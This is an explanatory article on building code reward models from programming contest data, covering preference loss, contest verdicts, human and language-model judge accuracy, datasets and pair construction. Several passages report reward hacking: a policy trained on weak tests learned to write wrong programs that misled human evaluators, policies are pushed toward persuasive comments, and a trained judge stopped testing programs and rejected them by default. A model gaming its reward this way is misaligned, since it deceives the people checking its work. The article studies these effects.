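# Reward models for code generation trained on programming contest results

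## What a code reward model does and what a programming contest records

A reward model for code is a neural network that takes a programming problem and a candidate program as input and returns a numerical score for the program. It does not run the program. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several programs a language model has written for the same problem, or to train the language model itself.

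The network learns to score from examples. For language models in general, these are usually human judgements, in which a person compares two answers and marks the better one. Programming contests provide examples that are marked without anyone having to judge the code by reading it, because the organisers run every submitted program against a set of tests and record the result.

### Policies, rewards and reward models

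Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error with a numerical reward. The *policy* is the part that acts, here the language model that writes the programs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the training loop for language models. The training software draws a problem from a dataset, the policy writes a complete answer, and a reward function turns the answer into a number. The software then updates the policy's parameters to make high-reward answers more likely and low-reward answers less likely. This repeats over thousands or millions of batches.

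"High" often means high relative to other attempts at the same problem. Suppose the policy generates four programs, and one earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25, so a simple version of the update pushes the policy towards the successful program with a weight of 0.75 and away from each of the others with a weight of 0.25. If all four had earned the same reward, every weight would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from that problem. The reward also applies to the whole program, so it doesn't identify which line was at fault.

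In textbook cases the reward is a simple rule, such as Lambert's example of a thermostat that earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target temperature. Many requests to a language model have no such rule. Lambert contrasts asking who the president of the United States is, which has a right answer, with choosing between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, which does not. For cases like the poems, developers train a reward model to predict which answer people would choose, and use its score as the reward.

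The standard recipe, which Lambert traces to OpenAI's InstructGPT model of 2022, has three steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions. They then collect pairs of answers, have people mark the better answer in each pair, and train the reward model on those marks. Finally, they train the language model with reinforcement learning, using the reward model to supply the reward. This last step usually includes a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates what people want, and the language model can learn to produce answers that score well without being good. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

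Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, but a reward model trained on a limited number of them can score many more attempts. Current training runs need some automatic score because they generate attempts faster than human judges could mark them. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run that generated over 100 million attempts in four weeks.

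### The Bradley-Terry model

The labels are comparisons between two answers, but the reward model has to score one answer at a time. A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects the two. Its original purpose, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, recount, was to rank sports teams. Each team has an unknown strength, and the chance that team A beats team B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength equals *e* raised to the power of a score, the formula becomes:

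P(A beats B) = sigmoid(score A − score B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. The further A's score rises above B's, the closer the probability gets to 1.

In reward modelling the two "teams" are two answers to the same prompt, and the match result is the label. For code, two programs for the same problem, with a label for which is better, make up a *preference pair*. Training adjusts the network so that the labels in the data become as probable as possible under the formula. For a single pair, the quantity to reduce is:

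loss = −ln P(better program beats worse program)

Suppose the network gives the better program a score of 2.0 and the worse one 1.0. The sigmoid of the difference, 1.0, gives a probability of 0.73, so the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. If the better program scored 3.0 higher, the loss would be about 0.05.

Each pair pushes its two scores apart with a force equal to one minus the probability that the network gives the labelled winner, which is 0.27 in the worked case and 0.73 in the reversed one. Pairs that the network already orders confidently in agreement with the label therefore change it very little, and pairs that it confidently orders the other way change it most. If the network has scored two programs sensibly but the label has them backwards, that pair pushes the network strongly in the wrong direction.

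The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability and the same loss as scores of 2.0 and 1.0, so a score of 2.0 by itself does not mean that a program works. This hardly matters for choosing among answers. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only to rank answers correctly and does not need exact probabilities.

Unlike a sports team, which plays many matches, an answer in a reward model's training data typically appears in a single comparison. By contrast, Sun and colleagues cite a public arena in which 130 chatbots met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per chatbot. One comparison is too few to estimate an answer's strength from results alone, so the reward model predicts the score from the answer's text. This also lets it score answers that were never in any comparison. Lambert explains that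 developers usually build a reward model by taking an existing language model and adding a small layer that converts its internal representation of the whole text into one number.

The label in the formula does not have to come from a person. *AceCoder* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) kept the Bradley-Terry loss and used test results to determine which of two programs was labeled better. *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did the same with problems from a collection of verified contest-style tasks.

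### Using the scores, or running the tests instead

The simplest use of a trained reward model is *best-of-N* sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes N programs for one problem, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring program becomes the answer. Zeng and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, on a set of coding benchmarks. The average result was 40.9 when they took the model's single most likely program and 49.3 when a reward model chose among 64 programs. A selector that found a correct program whenever the 64 contained one would have reached 72.3, so the policy had often written a correct program that did not receive the top score.

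In reinforcement learning, the same score is the reward in the loop described above, and training on it changes the policy. An error in the reward model then has more lasting effects, because training can reinforce the kinds of code that the model wrongly scores highly.

Developers can also score code without a learned model. They run the program on a *test suite*, a set of inputs with their expected outputs, and compute a *test-execution reward* from the results. In Lambert's example, the tests check that a Fibonacci function returns 0 for input 0, 1 for input 1 and 55 for input 10. The reward is usually 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. Some developers instead give partial credit in proportion to the *pass ratio*, the share of tests passed. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Zeng and colleagues trained some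 policies with their reward model and others with an all-or-nothing test reward.

A reward model trained on test results can score programs for problems that have no tests. Computing the reward by running tests instead requires a good test suite for every training problem, and Zhu and colleagues point out that such suites typically come from programming contests and are costly and limited in number. A reward model needs tests only to label its own training data, though how closely its scores match real test results depends on the model and that data.

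### Verdicts, points and standings

The two most relevant contests are the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for teams of university students, and the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for secondary-school students competing individually. In both, contestants receive a written problem that specifies the input and required output, and submit a program to a server.

In an invented example problem, a program gets a target number and a list of up to 200,000 whole numbers, and has two seconds to count the pairs in the list that add up to the target. One contestant's program checks every pair. It would return the right count for any list given enough time, but the longest list requires about 20 billion checks, so it runs out of time. Another contestant's program sorts the list first, which reduces the work to a tiny fraction of that. The first program fails only because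 of the time limit, which organisers choose with some care. Under the IOI rules for 2026, time and memory limits are generous, for example double what the expected solution requires.

The server runs each submission on tests that contestants cannot see and returns a verdict. ICPC's *Judging Notes* (2025) define five:

- Accepted: the submission was correct.
- Wrong Answer: the output was incorrect, or its format did not follow the problem statement.
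- Time Limit Exceeded: the program ran too long on at least one test.
- Runtime Error: the program crashed, for instance by dividing by zero or running out of memory.
- Compiler Error: the program did not compile, so the server never ran it.

These verdicts are only a coarse measure of a program's correctness. A program that uses a correct method but prints a forgotten debugging message receives Wrong Answer, the same verdict as one that uses a hopeless method, although the judging software ignores differences in spacing. The verdict on a rejected program also records only the first error the judging system found, so Time Limit Exceeded doesn't show whether the program would have passed the remaining tests or failed them all.

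A verdict is valuable partly because the tests are hidden. A contestant who knew the inputs could write a program that returned stored answers without solving the problem. The IOI treats any attempt to reconstruct the test data and tailor a program to it as cheating. Its criterion is whether the program would solve significantly fewer cases if the organisers replaced the tests with an equivalent set.

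The two families differ most in how they turn test results into credit. In the ICPC, all problems have equal value and a program earns credit only if the judges accept it, so the slow program that checks every pair earns nothing. Olympiads give partial credit by dividing a task into subtasks, each with its own tests and its own share of 100 points. A subtask often restricts the input to easier cases. If one subtask of the invented problem promised lists of at most 1,000 numbers, the slow program would earn only that subtask's points.

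This kind of partial credit is different from a pass ratio. A program's score on an IOI subtask is normally the minimum of its scores on the tests in that subtask, so a program that completely fails one test scores zero on the subtask. If a task has five subtasks, a program could pass 95 of 100 tests and still score zero by failing one test in each subtask. The Baltic Olympiad in Informatics (BOI) also groups its tests into subtasks, and its rules assign each test its own outcome. Anyone with a record of those outcomes can compute a pass ratio, which isn't possible from a single ICPC verdict.

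The most visible product of a contest is the standings table, which ranks contestants. ICPC ranks teams by the number of problems solved and breaks ties in favor of the team with fewer penalty minutes. Each solved problem adds the minutes from the start of the contest to the accepted submission, plus 20 for each earlier rejected attempt. In the notation of KTH's *Explanation of the scoring and scoreboard in ACM-ICPC contests*, "4/122" means that the team solved the problem on its fourth attempt after 122 minutes, for a penalty of 122 + 3 × 20 = 182 minutes. These results measure the team's speed and care, but a program is no worse for being accepted later in the contest.

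A contestant's total score at the IOI can also be the wrong label for any single program, because the IOI keeps the contestant's best result on each subtask across all submissions. In an example from its rules, a first program scores 30 points on one subtask and 10 on another, and a second program scores 0 and 40. The contestant receives 30 + 40 = 70 points, although each program scored only 40.

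The usable records are therefore those of single submissions: the verdict, the points in each subtask and, where the organisers keep them, the results of individual tests. These records can rank two programs, but only by a narrow standard. A reviewer who expected short lists might well prefer the program that checks every pair because it is easier to read, whereas an ICPC judge rejects it. An ICPC verdict also does not distinguish between two accepted programs, even when a person might strongly prefer one. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* that code can meet its functional requirements and still contain security flaws or be hard to understand. Human labels have weaknesses too, and Sun and colleagues assume in their analysis that annotators err more often when two answers are close in quality. The question is when a contest's record of two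 programs can replace a person's judgement that one of them is better.

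## Why people and language models struggle to say which program is better

Whether a contest record can replace a person's judgement depends on the two programs being compared. If only one works, which one is better is a matter of fact, though it can be hard to tell by reading the code. If both work, or neither does, the question has no answer until someone decides what "better" means.

### Three kinds of comparison

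The pair-counting problem from the previous section gives an example of each kind. Here is the core of two programs that go through the list once, checking whether a partner for each number has already appeared.

```python
# Program A
seen = Counter()
total = 0
for x in numbers:
    total += seen[target - x]
    seen[x] += 1
```

```python
# Program B
seen = set()
total = 0
for x in numbers:
    if target - x in seen:
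        total += 1
    seen.add(x)
```

Program A stores how many times each number has appeared, while program B stores only whether it has appeared. For the list 3, 3, 3 and the target 6, A returns 3, which is the correct number of pairs, and B returns 2. The two programs always agree on lists without repeated numbers, so someone who tries a few short lists could easily miss the difference. Only A is correct, whatever style of code the reader prefers.

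Program C checks every pair and runs out of time on long lists, so both B and C are wrong. Suppose the test suite has 12 short lists and 8 long ones, and B miscounts 5 lists spread over both groups. B passes 15 of the 20 tests and C passes 12, so B has the higher pass ratio, 0.75 against 0.60. Under olympiad scoring, with one subtask for short lists and one for long lists, B fails at least one test in each subtask and scores zero, while C earns the points for short lists. A developer who wants the quickest repair would choose B, which needs only a few changed lines, but someone who will only ever have short lists would choose C.

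Finally, suppose program D solves the problem correctly by sorting the list first. A and D both pass every test. A is shorter, but D can sort the list in place and use less extra memory. An annotator told to save memory would choose D, and one told to prefer short code would choose A. Two careful annotators told only to pick the better program can disagree without either making a mistake.

### How accurately developers compare programs

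*Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces CodePrefBench, a benchmark used to measure how well people choose between programs when there is a right answer. It has 660 pairs of programs that differ in correctness, 352 that differ in speed and 207 that differ in security. The researchers established the answers by running tests, counting processor instructions and applying a security analyser. The correctness pairs come from two collections of Python exercises, and each contains a human-written solution and a model-written one that fails a test.

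Eighteen software developers labelled the pairs, nearly all with more than two years of programming experience. Three developers judged each pair, and the majority choice became the label. Each developer spent an average of 7.8 minutes on a pair, for a total of 23.4 person-minutes per pair, which the researchers priced at $6.10 using California's minimum wage.

| What the pairs differ in | Developers' accuracy | Pairs left undecided | Best language model in 2024 |
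|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 84.9% | 18.8% | 68.9% |
| Speed | 74.9% | 10.6% | 81.2% |
| Security | 59.7% | 73.9% | 99.5% |

By this measure, between 15.1% and 40.3% of the tasks remained unsolved. But the scoring gives half credit for an undecided pair, which hides two different problems. On correctness, the developers picked the wrong program in only about 6% of pairs, and when they decided, they were right about 93% of the time. On security, they rated nearly three-quarters of the pairs as equally secure, so they mostly missed the flaw.

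Giving undecided pairs half credit also doesn't help someone collecting training data, because an undecided pair has no label. Almost a quarter of the correctness pairs were labeled wrongly or left undecided, after more than 20 minutes of skilled work on each.

The developers' confidence did not reliably predict their accuracy. None reported low confidence in any category, and they reported very high confidence more often on security than on speed, although they scored worse on security. Their notes suggest that correctness felt easier partly because they could test the programs by hand. This may also explain part of their 16-point lead over the best language model, which had only the text of the programs.

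Stating the criterion helped the models too. Liu and colleagues trained small language models to compare programs and normally told them which property to judge. Without this instruction, accuracy on the security pairs fell from 95.2% to 82.6% for one model and from 91.8% to 73.9% for another. On correctness, the first model improved by about two percentage points and the second lost between four and five.

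### Programs that look right

The programs in CodePrefBench were fixed before anyone judged them, whereas the programs a policy writes change during reinforcement learning. If the reward reflects human approval, the policy can learn to write programs whose faults people miss.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with ten university students experienced in Python. Each student saw a problem and one program and had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct. They could write test cases and run the program on them. The problems came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. The researchers counted a program as correct if it passed every test for its problem.

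The researchers wanted to train the policy on human ratings but had too few to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people had usually checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own, so the researchers rewarded the policy whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's. Passing the full test suite had a correlation of only 0.49 with human verdicts.

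After the policy's training, the students approved its programs 14.3 percentage points more often, although the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems that the policy got wrong both before and after training, the students accepted 29.6% of its programs before and 47.9% after. They spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless.

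Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a student wrote. After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five of a student's tests. They also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so they were harder to follow and students depended more on their tests. One program passed all the students' tests but failed nearly three-quarters of the full test suite. The earlier policy's program for the same problem passed more than twice as many tests in the full suite, but its clear structure made the error easy to find.

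The experiment had only ten evaluators, although nine of them made more errors after the training. The reward came from running two easy tests, so the experiment is as much a warning about weak tests as about human approval. When Wen and colleagues used the full test suite as the reward instead, the policy wrote more correct programs, and its wrong ones misled people far less often.

### Language models as judges

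A cheaper option is to give a language model the problem and the two programs and ask which program is better. Researchers call a model used this way a judge. A judge, like a reward model, usually works from the text without running the programs. Unlike a typical reward model, it writes its verdict in words, often after some reasoning, and may have had no special training for the task.

Early results were mixed. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano et al., 2025) tested eight models as judges of single functions. The best, GPT-4-turbo, a model from 2023, accepted half of the wrong functions as correct. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (Wang, Guo et al., 2025) found that some judges' scores closely tracked human scores for code translated between programming languages. But when the same kind of judge had to choose between two answers,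 it often changed its verdict if the answers appeared in the opposite order.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the evidence closest to contest data in *CodeJudgeBench*. They took 1,055 problems published between May 2023 and April 2025 on the contest and practice sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, and had strong language models write several programs for each. They ran the programs on tests and paired one that passed every test with one that failed at least one. This gave 2,103 pairs of complete solutions, alongside further pairs for repairing code and writing tests. They then showed each pair to 26 judges in both orders, so guessing would score 50%.

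Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on the complete solutions, at 82.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 79.2%. Most models that did not reason at length before answering scored below 60%, including several trained specifically as judges. Two AceCoder reward models, which Zeng and colleagues had trained on test results, scored 54.0% and 57.8%. Training on test results therefore did not guarantee that a model could spot the errors in a stronger model's programs.

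These models date from mid-2025, and newer models can solve many contest problems that these could not. The newer models are probably also more accurate judges, but the wrong programs they would have to judge have probably improved too. The 2025 results suggest that better wrong programs are harder to judge. Shown only the code, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 90% of the pairs that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written but on only 73% of the pairs it had written itself. The two sets cover different problems, so the gap may partly reflect a difference in difficulty.

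Jiang and colleagues also found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 98.9% on easy pairs to 62.2% on hard ones. Part of this drop is expected, because they defined hard pairs as those that few of the leading judges got right. The hard group was still the largest of the three, with 829 pairs.

#### Order, labels and comments

In CodeJudgeBench, swapping the order of the two programs changed some language models' accuracy as judges by as much as 14 percentage points, even though the order has no bearing on which program is better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet favoured the second program across all three tasks. Qwen3-32B was more accurate with the correct program first when judging complete solutions, but with it second when judging repairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected. Showing every pair in both orders exposes the problem, but it doubles the number of judgments and leaves no verdict where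 the two answers conflict.

Scoring each program separately avoids the order effect, but when ten of the judges did this on a scale from 1 to 5, about half of the pairs tied. One of them, QwQ-32B, gave the correct program the higher score in 46% of pairs and the lower score in 7%, with the rest tied. Breaking the ties at random would raise its accuracy to about 69%, compared with about 76% when it saw both programs together. A reward model rarely produces exact ties because its scores are continuous, but it also scores each program without seeing the other.

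Descriptions attached to the programs can change which one a language model judges to be better. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) added short notes to the judge's instructions without changing the code in the CodeJudgeBench pairs. One note described the first program as a refined revision and the second as the original draft. With Qwen3-4B as the judge, this note raised accuracy from 67.5% to 76.7% when the first program was correct, and lowered it from 75.4% to 65.5% when the second was. A note about the first program's confident tone had a similar effect.

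Qwen3-4B is a very small model by current standards, and the researchers' general-purpose Qwen judge gave an answer in the required format for only about 44% of inputs. But a larger GPT model's accuracy at picking a correct test case still fell from 77.5% to 62.5% after Zhao and colleagues added a note about rich formatting and trivia.

In practice nobody needs to tamper with the judge's instructions, because a policy can put similar claims in its own code comments. Studies disagree on how comments affect a judge's accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that leaving comments in the programs lowered the accuracy of two small judges on correctness by four to six points. They had trained these judges on code without comments, which may have made the comments more distracting. Jiang and colleagues found that comments helped slightly. Across 12 mostly larger judges, average accuracy was 69.3% without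 comments, 70.3% with them and 71.4% with the whole answer, including any explanation around the code. An accurate comment can help a judge follow the program, but training pushes a policy toward whatever comments raise its reward.

### Seeing the program run

Much of the difficulty described so far comes from having to predict what a program will do by reading it. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public website where people could run programs before choosing between them. A visitor typed a request, and two anonymous language models each wrote a program. The site ran both in isolated environments and showed the results side by side once both had finished, so that a faster model would gain no advantage. The visitor could click through a web page, play a game or edit the code before voting for one program, a tie or "both bad".

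The site opened in February 2025 with ten models and collected more than 14,000 conversations over five months. Most participants were unpaid visitors, but the researchers also recruited 15 experienced volunteers and gave them written guidelines. They kept only conversations that had at least two exchanges and in which code had run. This left 4,731 votes on requests ranging from web design and games to scientific computing and algorithmic problems.

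The BigCodeReward benchmark tested whether language models could predict the votes. Each model chose the first program, the second or a tie, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time. The models first saw only the conversation and code, and then also the execution results, such as text output and screenshots.

Of the 15 judges, 13 were more accurate when given the execution results. GPT-4o rose from 54.6% to 63.8%, and the best judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, rose from 58.7% to 66.2%. Qwen's accuracy rose from 56.4% to 76.5% on requests for diagrams, where a screenshot shows most of what matters, and by 11 points on algorithmic problems, the category closest to contests. The two exceptions were versions of InternVL3, the larger of which fell from 57.3% to 46.8%. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that some models do not reliably handle text and images together.

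Even when shown the results, these 2025 judges disagreed with at least a third of the votes. The votes also measure something different from a test suite. A visitor might run a sorting program once, see the right output and vote for it, even though it would fail on an empty list. But for a photo gallery, the visitor's reaction to the page may be the best measure available.

### Intent and taste

Human labels can add information that a request leaves out, as the photo gallery illustrates. Most requests for code, unlike contest problems, leave a lot unsaid, but the person who made the request knows what they meant. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, compared 13 judges and reward models with choices that developers made during their own work. The choices covered code completions inside an editor, edits to existing code and answers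 in a chat.

After the researchers discarded verdicts that changed with the order of the programs, the best model in each setting agreed with the developers on 68% of completions, 56% of edits and 67% of chat answers. Guessing would give 50%. The models tested included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025, and none was best in all three settings.

One example asks for a function that takes a list of daily share prices and reports, for each day, how many consecutive days up to then had prices no higher than that day's. The first completion handled every day in the same loop. The second set the first day's value explicitly and started the loop on the second day. Five of the eight judges with a consistent verdict preferred the first, more compact version, but the developer chose the second. In the chat setting, judges tended to favour longer explanations, while developers preferred shorter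 ones that dealt with their particular problem.

Training a model to write code that its users will accept requires data on people's preferences, which a contest archive can't supply.

Annotators do not always prefer the same program as the original developer. Mittal and colleagues asked annotators to judge 30 examples in each setting, and the majority matched the developer's choice on 83% of completions, 70% of chat answers and 67% of edits. The samples are small, but they suggest that a hired annotator often cannot tell what the developer wanted. Annotators can also disagree with each other. Liu and colleagues asked developers which of two programs they would use, starting with 309 tasks and ending with only 145 pairs on which the three annotators' choices did not conflict.

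Newer models still have this difficulty. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), He, Shan and colleagues examined nine computer science students' ratings of how readable 124 pieces of Java code were. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, the students agreed with one another at only 0.23. A single student agreed with the median rating of the other eight at 0.40, whereas Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 agreed with the students' median at 0.17 to 0.19. Two systems that combined several verdicts from a smaller model reached 0.46 and 0.52, which was statistically indistinguishable from the students.

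When raters disagree this much, one person's label reflects the person as much as the code, so a reward model needs labels from many people to learn a shared preference. Running two programs on a good set of tests is a better way to tell which one is correct than collecting more opinions.

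## Choosing the contest problems and the programs to compare

To compare programs by running them, a developer needs a problem with tests and at least two attempts at solving it. Public collections of contest problems usually include some tests, and some collections also include programs that contestants submitted.

### Collections of contest problems

Most collections draw on the same few contest and practice sites, such as Codeforces, AtCoder and Kattis. The APPS problems in the experiment with students come from *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021). *CodeNet* (Puri, Kung and colleagues, 2021) gathered submissions from AtCoder and Aizu, a Japanese practice site. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) assembled CodeContests to train a code-writing system. *TACO* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2023)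 merged older collections with newly gathered problems. *DeepCoder* (Luo, Tan and colleagues, 2025) selected problems for reinforcement learning, and *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) introduced HardTests, the largest collection in the table.

| Collection | Problems | Tests | Human programs and verdicts | Running time and memory of each program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 10,000 | 131,777 in total | 232,421, all correct | No |
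| CodeNet | 4,053 | Samples for 51% of problems | 13.9 million, with verdicts | Yes |
| CodeContests | 13,610 | About 96 per training problem | About 920 per training problem, marked correct or incorrect | No |
| TACO | 26,443 | About 52 per training problem | 1.54 million, all correct | No, only limits for some problems |
| DeepCoder | About 24,000 | At least 5 per problem | Official solutions, used to check the tests | No |
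| HardTests | 47,136 | Generated for the collection | Reference solutions of varying reliability | No |

Published counts can differ slightly. The abstract of the TACO paper gives 25,433 training problems and the main text 25,443, besides 1,000 test problems.

The datasets also share problems, so adding up their counts would overstate how many distinct problems there are. About 70% of TACO's problems were already in APPS or CodeContests. DeepCoder takes 7,500 problems from TACO, 16,000 from the SYNTHETIC-1 collection and 600 from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. HardTests includes all of TACO.

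CodeContests is the most convenient source of pairs of correct and incorrect programs, because it has both kinds, written by humans, for the same problems. APPS and TACO have only correct programs, so a developer has to find incorrect ones elsewhere. CodeNet has the most detailed records, with the type of error, processor time, memory, date and an anonymous user number for each submission. For Aizu problems, it also records how many tests the program passed, which gives a pass ratio. But most CodeNet problems are exercises at secondary school or early university level.

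Other collections concentrate on Codeforces. One of them, Code4Bench, holds 3,421,357 programs in 28 languages, according to *Codehacks* (2025). Codeforces truncates tests longer than about 400 characters when it displays them, so a copy of its pages lacks many of the largest tests. The USA Computing Olympiad (USACO) publishes its test data and official solutions, but Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, still had to hire competitive programmers to write the software that checks whether a new input is legal.

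Recent training projects have built their own large problem sets. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes 22,000 problems from online platforms and 16 families of competitions over two decades. The researchers kept a problem only if its tests gave consistent verdicts on reference and generated solutions. *PaCoRe* (2026) combines about 29,000 contest problems with 14,000 from recent open collections.

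### Problems written by language models

Contests produce new problems slowly, so some researchers use language models to write more. For AceCode-87K, Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite about 124,000 existing coding questions in the style of LeetCode and invent around 20 tests for each. A stronger model then wrote a program for each question. The researchers deleted every test that this program failed, then every question with fewer than five tests left. After this, 87,149 questions remained.

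Two larger sets are KodCode, with 447,000 problems, and rStar-Coder, with 418,000, according to Zhu and colleagues. In KodCode, a version of GPT-4o wrote both the solutions and the tests, and the pipeline ran them against each other. For rStar-Coder, a model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and the pipeline accepted the outputs if most of the solutions produced the same ones across the whole test suite.

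All three lack a trusted reference solution. Contest organisers have their own solution, which they can run on any new input to get the expected output. In AceCode-87K, if the checking program is wrong, the filter deletes correct tests and keeps any wrong test that agrees with the program.

The choice of problems affects the reward model. Zhu and colleagues trained one reward model on programs for DeepCoder problems and another on programs for KodCode problems. They then used each to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, on rStar-Coder problems. The policy trained with the DeepCoder reward model solved 15.95% of a set of Codeforces problems, compared with 11.58% for the one trained with the KodCode reward model. Its lead was 2.56 percentage points on CodeContests and 0.71 on LiveCodeBench. KodCode's weaker tests may not be the only reason for the gap, because Luo and colleagues had rejected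 KodCode as too easy for their model.

### Who writes the programs

Human submissions take little effort to collect, because contestants have already written them and the site has already judged them. One good way to pair them is to match a contestant's failed attempt with their later accepted one. RunBugRun pairs programs this way, and *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) uses it as one of its sources of correct and faulty programs. The two programs in a pair usually share variable names, layout and method, so much of the difference between them is the repair.

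Many submissions don't yield a usable pair. *Large Language Models for Programming* (2026) started with about 3,000 Codeforces submissions. About 600 had no accepted program by the same user for the same problem. Another 700 were for problems missing from the dataset that supplied the tests, and a similarity threshold removed about 900 more, leaving at most about 800.

Contestants' programs also differ from the ones a policy writes. In CodeNet, 57% of submissions are in C++, whereas much reinforcement learning for code uses Python. Li, Fu and colleagues removed the comments from TACO's programs, but language models often write comments. A reward model trained only on contestants' programs would have to score code unlike its training data.

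Sampling programs from several language models brings the data closer to the programs the reward model will score, and covers more kinds of mistake than a single model makes. Deng and colleagues built a test set for code judges from 900 programs, written by five language models and five competitive programmers for 39 USACO problems from 2026. The set has two rejected programs for each accepted one, and the rejected programs range from near-total failures to near misses.

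Deng and colleagues trained a judge that, unlike a reward model, can run code. It gives a verdict on one program at a time, and its training data was 20,000 model-written programs, 85% of them wrong. When the researchers rewarded only correct verdicts, the judge's tool calls fell from 4.9 per program to below one, and its accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%. Most of the training programs were wrong, so the judge was often rewarded for rejecting programs without testing them. Preference pairs remove this particular shortcut, because every pair contains one better and one worse program.

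*On-policy samples* are programs written by the same model whose output the reward model will later judge, so they contain the mistakes the reward model will need to detect. Zeng and colleagues drew 16 programs per question from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. They called these samples on-policy because they had built the reward model from the same language model, although they also used the reward model to choose among programs written by Llama and Mistral models.

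Zhu and colleagues took their programs from a reinforcement learning run that trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepCoder problems for 250 steps. The run sampled eight programs per problem and tested each one to compute the reward, so every program already had a label. They discarded programs from the first 100 steps, then paired programs that passed every test with programs that failed at least one, which gave 52,574 pairs. Because the policy improved during the run, its programs varied widely in quality.

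The resulting reward model, CodeScaler, also worked on programs by models from other families. On CodeContests problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct succeeded 15.90% of the time with a single program and 21.76% when CodeScaler chose among eight. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct, the figures were 18.41% and 25.10%. Both models are weaker than the policy that supplied the training programs, which reached 32.00% by the end of its training. The AceCoder reward models' low scores on CodeJudgeBench suggest that transfer to stronger models may be harder.

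### Correct programs for the wrong problem

A reward model trained on pairs of attempts at the same problem learns to spot errors. Because both programs in a pair usually address that problem, the model might learn to recognize good code without learning to check whether the code addresses the problem it was given. A policy could then earn high scores by writing polished code for a different problem.

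To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues added pairs in which the worse program was a solution to a different, randomly chosen problem. For the pair-counting problem, the worse program could be one that correctly finds the largest number in a list. About 30% of the training samples were pairs of this kind.

The researchers compared versions with different shares of these pairs. Using a test set that included mismatched programs, they measured the chance that a randomly chosen good program would outscore a randomly chosen bad one.

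| Share of mismatched pairs | Average score of mismatched programs | Chance that the good program scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −6.87 | 91.1% |
| 30% | −14.85 | 99.0% |
| 50% | −17.45 | 99.0% |

The average score of correct programs stayed between 8.2 and 8.6 in all three versions, so the extra pairs worked by lowering the scores of mismatched programs. Even without the extra pairs, the reward model usually gave mismatched programs negative scores. The gain is on the kind of error that the extra pairs demonstrate, so it doesn't show that the reward model became better at finding subtle bugs.

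### Clues that have nothing to do with correctness

If the better programs in the training data come from people and the worse ones from a language model, a reward model can lower its loss by recognising who wrote each program. This is an easy mistake to make with APPS or TACO, because all their human programs are correct and a language model is the obvious source of incorrect ones. The correctness pairs in CodePrefBench have the same pattern.

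Contest code contains many clues to who wrote it. *Source Code Authorship Attribution Does Not Generalize from Competitions to Classrooms* (2026) describes contest submissions as favourable conditions for software that identifies programmers by their style, and uses sets of up to 1,000 contestants. Telling human programs from those of a single language model is probably easier, but a reward model that learns to do this can't use it in reinforcement learning, where the policy writes every program.

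The programming language can be a clue too. In the CodeContests training set, 47% of the Python programs are correct but only 27% of the C++ programs. If a developer draws one program in each language at random and keeps only the pairs with exactly one correct program, the Python program is the correct one about 71% of the time at these average rates. A reward model could reach that accuracy by always ranking the Python program higher. Pairing only programs in the same language and from the same kind of author removes both clues.

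### Problems and programs seen before

Contest problems stay online for years, so many of them are probably in language models' pre-training data. Zeng and colleagues gave this as a drawback of TACO. A policy that has memorised a solution may write it every time, leaving no failed programs to compare it with. A reward model built from the same language model may recognise a well-known solution without learning to check an unfamiliar one.

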